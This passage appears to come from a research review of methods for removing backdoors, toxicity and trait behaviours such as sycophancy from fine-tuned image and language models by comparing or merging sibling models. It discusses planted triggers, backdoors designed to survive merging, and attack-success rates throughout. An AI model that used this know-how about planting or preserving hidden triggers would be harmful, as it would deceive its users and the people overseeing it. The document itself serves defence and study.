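The strength α was chosen on a validation set. With 2,000 triggered images, the method reduced attack success from above 91% to below 2% in all nine combinations of three datasets and three triggers. The repaired models kept about 96% of their accuracy on average. The method compares a model with its own later version, so it doesn't need siblings.

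When the trigger is unknown, the defender has to estimate it. The researchers used an existing tool, DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model treat all images alike. They tested this on CLIP models that had learned their backdoors from images with captions:

| Trigger | Attack success: before | Known trigger | Estimated trigger | Accuracy: before | Known trigger | Estimated trigger |
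|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch of noise | 84.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 61.7% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| A slight warping of the image | 93.1% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 56.9% |

An estimated trigger removed the backdoors about as well as the real one, but usually reduced accuracy more. It was less reliable on a larger CLIP model, where the patch still worked on 15.3% of images. DECREE also can't detect a fourth backdoor, BadCLIP, so the defence had nothing to subtract. When given the real trigger, the defence reduced BadCLIP's success rate on the larger model from almost 100% to 0.1%. The method also removed almost all traces of backdoors designed to survive merging, with little loss of accuracy.

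Abdelraheem and colleagues did use siblings in one experiment. They took trigger vectors from a backdoored model trained on ImageNet and subtracted them from siblings trained on CIFAR100 and on SUN397, a set of photographs of places. In the CIFAR100 sibling, which had the same triggers and the same planted label, attack success fell to about 0.5% or less. In the SUN397 sibling, it fell to between 1% and 5%, even though the planted label was different. The vector therefore seems to contain the reaction to the trigger more than any particular wrong answer. Subtracting it sometimes also made the sibling less accurate. For the faint noise trigger, accuracy on SUN397 fell from 74.8% to 62.9%.

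### Isolating the unique part

Most unwanted habits have no known trigger, and many developers have no matched control, but they may have other models fine-tuned from the same base. DeVec, a method Damirchi and colleagues published in December 2025, uses these models to split a task vector into a shared part and a unique part, one weight matrix at a time.

The split depends on the directions in which a matrix can change a layer's output, which together make up its column space. If U contains perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the column space of a weight difference W, then

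P = UUᵀ

is a projection. It leaves a vector inside the column space unchanged and deletes whatever is perpendicular to it. To compare two siblings, DeVec multiplies their projections and finds the eigenvectors of P₁P₂, the directions that this product only stretches or shrinks. The factor, called the eigenvalue, is the squared cosine of the angle between matching directions in the two column spaces. A direction that both siblings changed has an eigenvalue of 1, and one that is perpendicular to everything the other sibling changed has an eigenvalue of 0.

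Real siblings never line up perfectly, so DeVec counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23°. It builds a projection P(shared) from these directions and splits the weight difference:

W(shared) = P(shared) W

W(unique) = W − W(shared)

Suppose a toxic sibling's weight difference acts in two perpendicular directions, and another fine-tune's difference has one direction 10° from the first and none near the second. The eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0, so both models share the first direction, and only the toxic sibling has the second.

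Damirchi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on toxic text to get a toxic task vector, then removed the parts that this vector shared with the task vectors of other fine-tunes downloaded from the web, such as models trained on physics, Roman history or following instructions. The paper's main text gives the number of these other fine-tunes as seven, but its appendix lists ten. They then subtracted a multiple of the remainder from the base model. They measured toxicity on ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about minority groups, and averaged the scores on four control tests of maths, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages.

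| What they subtracted from Llama-2-7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Reduction | Control tests | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.1 | – | 35.9 | – |
| The whole toxic task vector | 73.1 | 6.0 | 31.5 | 4.4 |
| Only its unique part | 32.1 | 47.0 | 34.2 | 1.7 |

Subtracting the unique part removed about 28 points of toxicity for each point lost on the control tests, compared with 1.4 for the whole vector. The 47% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original toxicity. Subtracting a larger multiple removes more toxicity but eventually lowers scores on the control tests, so each row shows only one of many possible trade-offs.

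The advantage was smaller on a second benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, for which the researchers trained a separate toxic model. Subtracting the whole vector lowered that model's toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3, and subtracting only the unique part lowered it to 5.9. An earlier method, Model Surgery, did about as well as DeVec without needing other fine-tunes. It trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to find the weights involved in toxicity. It reached 39.9 on ToxiGen and 5.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, and scored 34.9 on the control tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that locating a behaviour first makes subtraction more precise, but weaker evidence that comparing siblings is the best way to locate it.

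DeVec also edited the base model, whose toxicity came from its original training, so the paper doesn't test undoing what a faulty sibling learned. Subtracting the unique part once from such a sibling would leave the base plus the shared part, which is what a developer wants if the split is right.

### How the pool and the threshold affect the edit

Accuracy on the control tests fell most when the pool held only two other fine-tunes, Meta's chat model and an uncensored chat model. It fell more slowly with larger pools, and the full pool gave the best balance between toxicity and accuracy. Some of the slower decline is expected, because removing more shared directions makes the remaining vector smaller. The pools also differed in content, and a pool of two chat models can reveal only what the toxic model shares with chat models.

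When Damirchi and colleagues set the threshold too high, they misclassified shared directions as unique, and accuracy on the control tests fell sharply as they subtracted more. At 0.8, they misclassified some unique directions as shared, and more toxicity remained.

"Shared" can also mean two things. For three or more siblings, the paper describes multiplying all the projections together, which finds directions that every sibling changed. This test gets stricter as siblings are added. If each sibling has a single direction and the cosine between any two is 0.97, the eigenvalue is 0.94 for two siblings but 0.78 for eight, which is below the threshold. In the toxicity experiment, the researchers instead applied the method repeatedly, apparently with one fine-tune at a time. This removes a direction if any other fine-tune has it, which suits a search for a habit that only one sibling learned.

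### Two weak points in the projections

The method can fail when training has changed all the weights. A weight difference then usually has full rank, so a square one can change the output in every direction, and its projection is the identity matrix. If P₂ is the identity, P₁P₂ equals P₁, so everything in the toxic sibling's column space counts as shared and the unique part is zero. This would happen even if the second sibling had barely changed in the direction that matters, because U does not depend on how strong a change is.

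Meta trained all the weights of its chat model, so the problem should have arisen in the toxicity experiment. The paper doesn't say how the researchers dealt with it. Since the edit worked, either their code limited the rank, or the effect came from matrices with more outputs than inputs, whose column spaces can't fill the output space.

One remedy is to keep only the strongest directions of each difference. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this when comparing a backdoored model with its clean sibling. Most of the strongest directions in the two weight updates were well aligned, but a few in the backdoored update were nearly perpendicular to everything in the clean one, and these carried the backdoor. A single projection removes them. The backdoor took over a few of the directions that would otherwise have served the task, without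 making the update larger or adding directions to it, so a search for unusually large changes would miss it. For developers without a clean sibling, the paper trains the base model for a few steps and uses the result as a substitute.

DeVec's other weak point is that a product of projections is generally not symmetric, so P₁P₂ differs from P₂P₁. Both have the same eigenvalues, but the eigenvectors of P₁P₂ that matter lie in the first sibling's column space and those of P₂P₁ in the second's. Suppose the toxic sibling changed the output only along (1, 0) and the other sibling only along (0.96, 0.28). The eigenvalue is 0.92 in either order, so the direction is shared. The order still affects the result:

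| Order | Shared direction | Length of the toxic sibling's unique part |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sibling first | (1, 0) | 0% of the original |
| Other sibling first | (0.96, 0.28) | 28% of the original |

With four or more projections, even the eigenvalues can depend on the order, so a direction could pass the threshold in one order and fail in another. The eigenvectors also may not be perpendicular, although the paper's formulas assume they are. A user could run the method in several orders and check whether the edits agree. Averaging the projections instead of multiplying them would give a symmetric matrix that doesn't depend on the order, but this would require a new threshold.

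### Siblings with opposite habits

Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, avoids the search for a good reference by training one. It fine-tunes two siblings from the same model, one on answers that show a trait and one on answers that show its opposite, and subtracts their weights:

w = θ(trait) − θ(opposite)

The subtraction cancels what the siblings have in common, such as the format of the answers. Subtracting kw from the original model, where k sets the strength, should then suppress the trait.

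Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with subtracting an ordinary task vector, derived from a model trained only on answers with the trait. In the system prompt, they told the edited model to be evil, make things up or flatter the user, and a language-model judge scored the trait from 0 to 100. They measured maths accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

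| Model and trait | Trait: no edit | Task vector | Contrastive | Maths: no edit | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, making things up | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama, flattery | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, making things up | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
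| Qwen, flattery | 64.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 80.4 |

The contrastive version suppressed the trait more in all six cases, but in two of them it also destroyed most of the model's ability to do maths. The strength, k, may be partly responsible. Perin and colleagues chose the k that best added the trait to a model, then reversed its sign for removal. A smaller k might have preserved the model's maths ability. The two methods also used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second sibling.

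The same paper introduces a way to turn a direction in the activations into a permanent change to the weights. This could help a developer whose comparison found an activation direction and who doesn't want to steer the model every time it runs. The edit to a weight matrix is α times

ΔW = s qᵀ, with q = Σᵢ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

Here s is the activation direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the layer's average input on text where the trait matters. The input patterns vᵢ and their strengths σᵢ come from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix. On the average input, this edit moves the layer's output along s, or in the opposite direction if α is negative.

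ΔW has the same overall size as the original matrix, so the chosen values of α, between 0.03 and 0.05, made the edit 3–5% of the size of each matrix it changed. The edit brought the trait scores to 14.6 for Llama's flattery and to 3.1 or less in the other five cases. Maths accuracy fell by 5.9 points in one case and by less than a point in three, and rose slightly in the other two. Each direction came from a single model given contrasting prompts, so the edit still needs testing with a direction found by comparing siblings.

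### How separate habits are

All these edits assume that a habit is stored in a mostly separate part of the model, and there is some evidence for this. Abdelraheem and colleagues split a backdoored model's task vector into the trigger vector and the rest, and applied the two at many strengths. Over a wide range, the combined model's predictions rarely differed from those of a model with only the relevant part. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), removing the subspace that all languages share made a model forget facts in every language. Removing what was specific to one language affected mainly that language, with a modest loss of usefulness.

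DeVec's experiments with image classifiers support the same conclusion. Damirchi and colleagues tried to improve CLIP on a dataset using only task vectors from nine other datasets. The shared parts raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 61.5% and the unique parts raised it to 55.3%, as expected if the shared parts contain the skills that transfer. However, every pair of task vectors had its own shared part, so the researchers had many more strengths to tune with the shared parts than with the unique ones.

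Other results suggest that unwanted habits overlap. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with eight backdoors in each. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words, which made the model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or state that its name was Bob or Alice. They then trained each model for 20 steps to ignore one of the triggers, by inserting it into ordinary text and keeping the normal continuation.

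Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also removed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not have this effect, so further training alone does not explain the loss. The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed each component about as much as removing the other backdoor did. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two patterns of change and the remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four models, and 0.72 in a fifth. Attack success usually stayed high until this distance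 was small enough, then fell steeply.

All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. If so, the experiment overstates how much the planted behaviours have in common. But *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also reports removing unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms they share with a backdoor that the defender plants.

Overlap helps when both habits are unwanted but is a problem when one of them is useful. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a model that abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees may be showing a broader tendency to revise its answers in response to what it reads. Suppressing that tendency could make the model worse at accepting valid corrections. The paper therefore gives each weight two scores, for how much removing it should reduce sycophancy and how much removing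 it should disturb useful behaviour. Before removing any weights, it protects those that score highest on the second measure.

Ordinary traits overlap too. When Perin and colleagues edited Qwen to stop it making things up, its score for evil fell from 69.9 to almost zero and its score for flattery fell from 64.7 to 6.6. Editing Qwen to be less evil had a smaller effect on making things up, lowering that score only from 79.9 to 69.8. A researcher who had found the direction used in the first edit by looking for invented facts might have thought it was specific to making things up.

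The overlap can also be measured in advance. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, remove part of what a single model learned by looking for a change f to subtract from its task vector τ. For each layer, they minimise

‖(τ − f)P(F)‖² + λ‖f P(R)‖² + γ‖f‖²

P(F) projects onto the main directions of the layer's inputs for the examples to forget, and P(R) does the same for the examples to retain. The first term makes the remaining task vector inactive on the inputs to forget, the second discourages changes that affect the other inputs, and the third keeps f small. DeVec has to label each direction as shared or unique, whereas this method can remove part of a direction. If each set of inputs has a single direction and the cosine between them is c, the solution removes

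1 / (1 + γ + λc²)

of the change along the direction to forget. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, it removes all of the change if the directions are perpendicular, 80% if c is 0.5 and only 55% if c is 0.9.

Before editing anything, Tang and colleagues calculate a separability score to identify requests the method can't satisfy, such as removing a random selection of training examples, which has no directions of its own. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, and on one language model with 3 billion parameters. A similar score for sibling models could compare inputs that bring out the faulty habit with inputs that need the shared skills.

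### Checks after the edit

A developer should first measure the original behaviour, using prompts that played no part in the edit, because a good result on a substitute can mislead. When Abdelraheem and colleagues used an estimated trigger, the real one sometimes still worked after the estimated one had stopped working. Ending the edit at that point would have left part of the backdoor in place, so they kept increasing α for about ten more steps, as long as accuracy stayed above a set minimum.

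The developer should also compare the edited model's logits with those of a clean sibling, because a weakened habit may no longer show in the answers.

Shared skills need several tests because a single broad test can miss the loss of one of them. The contrastive edit that reduced Llama's maths accuracy from 77.1% to 0.3% lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 68.3% to 64.2%. Qwen lost most of its maths ability, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point.

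A repair can also harm performance on unrelated tasks. Abdelraheem and colleagues compared their method with CleanCLIP, which removes backdoors by training on 100,000 clean captioned images. They tested both repaired models on CIFAR100, which was not part of the repair. CleanCLIP lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 48.4%, while subtracting the trigger vector left it almost unchanged.

If the reference was an average of unrelated siblings, subtracting the difference adds a share of their habits to the repaired model, so the developer should test for those too. The developer should also test whether the repaired model kept the faulty sibling's useful skills, because the difference includes any that only this sibling learned.

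The last check is whether later training brings the behaviour back. Suppose again that the planted answer starts 4 logits behind the correct one in the base, and that the faulty sibling's training adds 10. An edit that removes 70% of that increase leaves the planted answer 1 logit behind. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token then no longer gives it. But if later training happens to raise the planted answer by 2 logits, it is ahead again, whereas in a clean sibling the same training would leave it 2 behind.

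Damirchi and colleagues did not retrain their edited model, so it is unknown whether the toxicity would have returned. Customers often fine-tune a model further, so training the edited model for a few steps on harmless data would show whether the edit survives ordinary use. Training on a few explicit examples of the fault is a stricter test. The limited-parameter method of Kane and colleagues seems well suited to it. If the edited model learns the fault faster than a sibling that never had it, the edit probably hid part of the fault instead of removing it.

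## Selective merging compared with plain averaging

Some methods merge siblings into one model, as averaging does, but choose which weight changes to keep. Most come from researchers who want a single model that can do every sibling's task, so they are designed to preserve what only one sibling learned. Removing a habit requires discarding what only one sibling learned, so each method's usefulness here depends on how it treats a change that one sibling made alone.

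### TIES and DARE

TIES, a method from 2023, merges the siblings' task vectors in three steps. First, it sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it chooses the sign, positive or negative, whose changes are larger in total. Finally, it averages the changes with that sign and ignores the rest. If three siblings changed a weight by 3, 2 and −1, and the first step zeroes none of these changes, TIES changes that weight by 2.5 in the merged model, while plain averaging would change it by 1.33.

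The average in the last step also leaves out siblings that did not change the weight. If only sibling 1 changed it, by 3, TIES keeps the full 3, while plain averaging over three siblings would reduce it to 1. This helps preserve what only one sibling learned, whether it is a useful skill or an unwanted habit.

DARE, from 2024, sets randomly chosen entries of each task vector to zero and enlarges the rest. If it drops 90% of the changes, it multiplies the others by ten, so the total change stays about the same. Because the choice is random, it doesn't depend on whether a change belongs to a habit or a skill, or on whether other models share it.

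Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, tested both methods on backdoors. They merged pairs of siblings fine-tuned from the language model RoBERTa-large on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). In all 30 pairings, TIES left a higher attack success rate than plain averaging did. For example, when they merged an SST-2 sibling that had a rare-word trigger with a clean one, the trigger still worked on 69.2% of inputs with TIES and 39.3% with plain averaging.

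DARE gave uneven results. In one MNLI merge of two backdoored siblings, the rare-word trigger worked on 11.6% of inputs, about as often as on a clean model, while the fixed-sentence trigger worked on 90.6%. The merged model apparently resembled the sibling with the fixed-sentence trigger much more than the other.

### Consensus masks

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, introduced a rule that does drop what is unique. They add up the task vectors of all the siblings, each trained on a different task, and call a weight important to sibling t if

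|τₜ| ≥ λ |τ(sum) − τₜ|

The left side is the size of the sibling's own change to that weight, and the right side is λ times the size of all the other siblings' changes combined. A higher λ makes the test stricter. The researchers chose λ for each task from values between 0.2 and 0.6, based on validation accuracy.

Consensus merging then counts how many siblings each weight matters to. Weights that matter to none are called "catastrophic", because they only interfere, and weights that matter to exactly one are called "selfish". The method resets both kinds to their base values and keeps the weights that matter to at least two siblings. It therefore deletes a change unique to one sibling, which averaging would only shrink to 1/n of its size.

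Here is an invented example with five weights, three siblings and λ = 0.4. The merged sum is multiplied by ⅓ to make it comparable with the average:

| Weight | Changes in siblings 1, 2 and 3 | What the changes do | Important to | Plain average | Consensus merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | A skill all three share | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 0 | A skill of siblings 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
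| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | Sibling 1's unwanted habit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 3 | A useful skill of sibling 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6, 4, 0 | A skill of siblings 1 and 2, plus 2 units of the habit | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Consensus merging removes the habit from the third weight, but it also removes sibling 3's useful skill. In the fifth weight it does no better than averaging, because the habit overlaps with a skill that two siblings share. A developer who only wants to repair sibling 1 could use the same count to reset only that sibling's third weight, leaving its changes at (3, 2, 0, 0, 6).

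The result depends on λ. At 0.6, the first weight would count as important to none of the siblings, since each changed it by 3, which is less than 0.6 times the other two siblings' combined change of 6, or 3.6. If n siblings change a weight by the same amount, it passes the test only when λ is at most 1/(n − 1). For eight siblings that limit is 0.14, which is below the lowest value Wang and colleagues tried. Their rule, applied unchanged to eight siblings that learned much the same things, could therefore discard the weights on which they agree. Using the mean of the task vectors instead of the sum would avoid this, but much smaller changes would then pass the test, and these might only be noise.

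### What consensus masks do to accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on up to 20 image tasks with CLIP and up to 11 language tasks with T5-large. In the table, task arithmetic adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a number chosen on validation data. Consensus merging drops some weights first, then does the same.

| Tasks and model | Separate siblings | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Consensus merge |
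|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 image tasks, smaller CLIP | 92.8% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| 20 image tasks, smaller CLIP | 91.3% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 65.4% |
| 20 image tasks, larger CLIP | 94.7% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 language tasks, T5-large | 85.9% | 60.5% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| 11 language tasks, T5-large | 78.7% | 55.2% | 63.6% | 64.0% | 67.5% |

Most of the gain on the image tasks came from dropping weights that were not important to any sibling. Across three sizes of CLIP and three sets of tasks, this improved on task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Also dropping the weights that were important to only one sibling, which the researchers describe as a non-negligible share of the total, added another 0.7 to 1.4 points. When the researchers applied the masks to a TIES merge, this second step never helped and lowered results by up to 1.3 points.

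Dropping the weights important to only one sibling lowered accuracy on the language tasks by 2.4 to 6.1 points when the siblings were trained with (IA)³, a method that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Those weights evidently held useful skills, as expected when each sibling has learned a different task. Siblings that share a task should lose less accuracy. But Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the masks remove unwanted behaviour.

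More recent comparisons have the same limit. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) merged siblings fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* and scored the results on a scale where 1 means as good as the separate siblings. Task arithmetic scored 0.71, DARE 0.81, TIES 0.88 and consensus merging 0.94. Merging the siblings repeatedly during training, instead of once at the end, raised all four scores to between 0.86 and 0.95. Repeated merging would be a poor way to remove a habit, because the faulty sibling could relearn it from its training data after every merge.

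Two other experiments by Wang and colleagues bear on what any merge does to a habit. In the first, they multiplied the summed task vector by a single sibling's mask, which switches off the weights that don't matter to that sibling. For eight image tasks, this restored average accuracy to 92.6%, compared with 92.8% for the separate siblings. The mask depends on the sibling's own task vector, so the merged model alone is not enough to recover the skill. Still, most of what each sibling learned was present in the sum, though it no longer worked properly. If the same is true of habits, a habit that disappears from a merged model's behavior may still be present in its weights.

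In the second experiment, the researchers trained each of the eight siblings by changing a separate, randomly chosen set of weights, with no overlap between sets. Average accuracy still fell from 89.8% to 68.8% after merging, about the same relative loss as with ordinary siblings. Changes to different weights can therefore disrupt one another. In a real network, the habits in the five-weight example would interact even where they occupy separate rows of the table.

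### Module switching

Li and colleagues' own method builds a new model by taking some weight matrices from one sibling and the rest from another, without averaging any of them. The idea is that a backdoor depends on a chain of altered matrices, and that replacing some of them breaks the chain. Different backdoors are unlikely to involve the same altered matrices, so the method may work even when each sibling has its own backdoor.

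The theoretical argument concerns a network with two layers and no nonlinear step between them. If W₁ and W₂ are the base weights and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes from fine-tuning, the output for an input x is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₂W₁x + (W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁)x + ΔW₂ΔW₁x

The first term is the base model's behavior. The argument treats the other terms as the backdoor and drops the last one because it is small. Combining one layer from each sibling gives two possible switched models. Li and colleagues prove that, on average, the outputs of these two models are at least as far in total from the two siblings' outputs as the averaged model's output is. They conclude that switching suppresses backdoors better than averaging.

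The proof is correct but provides little information about switching. Under its assumptions, the averaged model's output lies exactly halfway between the siblings' outputs, and any point on the line between two others has the smallest possible total distance to them. Any model, including a much more dangerous one, would therefore pass the same test.

Nor does a larger distance mean a weaker backdoor. Suppose that on a triggered input, the backdoored sibling's first-layer change adds (2, 0) to the output and its second-layer change adds (0, 2), while a clean sibling adds nothing:

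| Model | Backdoor's effect on the output | Length of the effect | Total distance to the two siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored sibling | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Average | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Switched model | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

The switched models are further from the siblings, but they contain more of the backdoor than the average does.

The term that the proof leaves out may better explain the method's success. It contains the product ΔW₂ΔW₁. A backdoor depends on this product if one layer detects the trigger and the next acts on it. Averaging with a clean sibling leaves a quarter of the product, whereas switching either layer removes it. Li and colleagues found that this term was less than 4% as large as the others in RoBERTa's attention matrices, but they compared the sizes of whole matrices, and the term could still matter on the few inputs that contain the trigger.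 They also simulated 1,000 small networks, some with nonlinear steps, and found the switched models furthest from the backdoors. However, the "backdoors" in those networks were random numbers, so no layer detected a trigger for the next to act on.

### Choosing the modules and the candidate

RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with six main matrices each, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to assign its matrices to two siblings. Li and colleagues score an assignment with five rules. Three penalise taking connected matrices from the same sibling, whether the matrices are in the same layer, in neighbouring layers or linked by connections that skip layers. The fourth penalises using one sibling more than the other, and the fifth rewards variety between layers. An evolutionary search repeatedly makes small changes to the best assignments and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The search takes 2.6 hours on an ordinary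 processor and needs no data or trained weights, so the resulting assignment can be used for any two models with the same architecture.

An assignment for two siblings gives two candidate models, since either sibling can take either role. To choose between them, the method needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class:

1. For each class, it constructs an artificial input that a model assigns to that class, starting from random values. It does this for both siblings and for their average.
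2. It compares the final-layer activations for this input with those for clean examples of the other classes. The class with the largest distance is the suspected target of the backdoor, because backdoored models tend to represent triggers very differently from ordinary inputs.
3. It chooses the candidate whose activations on clean examples are furthest from the averaged model's activation for the suspected class.

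Much of the benefit of selective merging comes from choosing between its two candidates. Over the six pairs of backdoored siblings on SST-2, plain averaging left a mean attack success rate of 40.2%. The mean was 37.2% across both candidates and 32.4% across the chosen ones. Switching from plain averaging to selective merging accounts for 3.0 points of the 7.8-point reduction, and picking the better candidate accounts for the other 4.8. For one pair, the rejected candidate had a rate of 72.4%, which is worse than plain averaging.

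### Results against averaging

The table shows attack success rates on SST-2. Where both siblings have a backdoor, the rate is the mean for the two triggers. Li and colleagues call the rare-word attack BadNet, the fixed-sentence attack InsertSent and the synonym attack LWS.

| Siblings merged | Plain average | TIES | DARE | Module switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words and fixed sentence | 31.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 22.0% |
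| Rare words and synonyms | 62.2% | 77.1% | 61.4% | 40.4% |
| Rare words and a clean sibling | 39.3% | 69.2% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Synonyms and unusual sentence structure | 51.1% | 66.8% | 55.5% | 52.9% |
| Unusual sentence structure and a clean sibling | 24.9% | 30.0% | 38.2% | 25.5% |

All the merged models in the table kept about 96% accuracy on clean reviews. Across the three text datasets, module switching had a lower attack success rate than averaging in 24 of the 30 pairings. In the six exceptions, the only triggers were synonym substitutions or unusual sentence structures. Switching did worst relative to averaging on news topics, where merging a clean sibling with one that had a sentence-structure backdoor gave an attack success rate of 48.0% with switching and 36.4% with averaging.

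On images, the two methods often tied because averaging had already brought the backdoor rate close to the clean model's. On CIFAR-10, one pair of backdoored siblings had a rate of 12.2% after averaging and 11.4% after switching, and another had 10.2% after either method. Switching was clearly better for a pair that included a physical-object trigger, with a rate of 18.5% compared with 39.5% for averaging. On TinyImageNet, switching reduced one pair's rate from 8.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 84.2%.

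The advantage also shrinks with more siblings. With three backdoored siblings of RoBERTa-large, switching gave rates of 8.7%, 18.1% and 15.2%, while averaging gave 9.2%, 20.7% and 15.9%. In a fourth combination, switching was slightly worse, at 13.0% against 11.5%. Someone with several siblings would gain little from switching instead of averaging, unless some of the siblings share a backdoor.

Li and colleagues tested that case with four siblings, two sharing one backdoor and two sharing another. Switching lowered the mean rate from 31.9% to 20.5%, from 62.2% to 55.7% and from 46.4% to 33.3%. The averages match the earlier results for two siblings exactly, as they would if the second model in each pair were a copy of the first. Separately trained siblings with the same backdoor might behave differently.

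Most of the text experiments poisoned 20% of the training data. When only 1% was poisoned, switching did worse than averaging on the rare-word and fixed-sentence pair (50.9% against 42.8%) and better by only two or three points on two other pairs. All the tests used classifiers, so it is unknown whether switching works on models that write text.

Module switching's gains are not evidence that locating a behaviour helps, because the method would assign the same matrices to the same roles whatever the backdoor was. Choosing the candidate does involve looking for signs of a backdoor, but this identifies a suspected class, not the weights responsible. Three searches with different seeds gave attack success rates of 22.0%, 23.5% and 30.0% for the rare-word and fixed-sentence pair, all below the 31.9% for averaging. The researchers attribute the effect to broad disruption of the network that does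 not rely on particular critical points.

### Masking suspected backdoor weights

A merging method can also try to find the weights responsible for a fault and leave them out. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CALM* that weights chosen for one task alone may not help the merged model, so the choice should depend on how the merged model does on all tasks. However, judging a merge by accuracy alone gives no reason to drop a backdoor that doesn't lower accuracy. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes how merging carries the backdoor part of a sibling's task vector into the merged model.

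*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two masks. One marks weights through which the tasks interfere with one another, and the other marks suspected backdoor weights. Since the trigger is unknown, the method computes a substitute, a change to the input images that misleads the merged model, and looks for weights that are especially sensitive to it. The merged model uses the base model's values for all the marked weights. The method also learns how much of each task vector to include, using unlabelled test images.

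The researchers merged six CLIP siblings, each trained on a different image task, with backdoors in two or four of them. Their ablation separates the contributions of the parts:

| Merge | Two backdoored: accuracy | Two backdoored: attack success | Four backdoored: accuracy | Four backdoored: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.5% | 53.8% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| TIES | 74.6% | 47.4% | 71.9% | 77.1% |
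| Learned proportions, no masks | 85.5% | 37.1% | 85.6% | 40.7% |
| With the interference mask | 85.9% | 37.7% | 86.6% | 44.8% |
| With both masks | 85.2% | 35.8% | 85.9% | 36.1% |

The full method beats plain averaging by 18 and 33 points, but most of that comes from learning the proportions. Adding the backdoor mask to the interference mask lowered attack success by 1.9 points with two backdoored siblings and by 8.8 with four. Using both masks lowered it by only 1.3 and 4.7 points compared with using none. These figures are averages over all six tasks. On the two tasks whose siblings had backdoors, the triggers still worked on 64.5% of images, down from 93.1% with plain averaging.

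In a further test, Yang and colleagues added a clean sibling for every backdoored one. Averaging the clean and backdoored siblings for the same task left an attack success rate of 29.5% in the smaller set and 33.6% in the larger one. The full method lowered these rates to 24.5% and 27.1% and raised accuracy by 2.0 and 5.7 points. The averaged versions had accuracies of 83.8% and 81.1%, well above the plain averages in the table, so the researchers probably used a better method than plain averaging to combine the tasks.

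### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that takes one set of siblings, finds a unique behaviour by comparing them, removes it, and checks whether this works better than averaging the same siblings. The comparisons that come closest each lack part of it:

| Comparison with averaging | How it locates the fault | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus masks | Compares the siblings' weight changes | Accuracy only |
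| Module switching | Does not locate it | Attack success and accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues' masks | Searches for inputs that mislead the merged model | Attack success and accuracy |
| Subtracting a defender's own backdoor during averaging | Uses a planted backdoor as a substitute | Attack success and accuracy |

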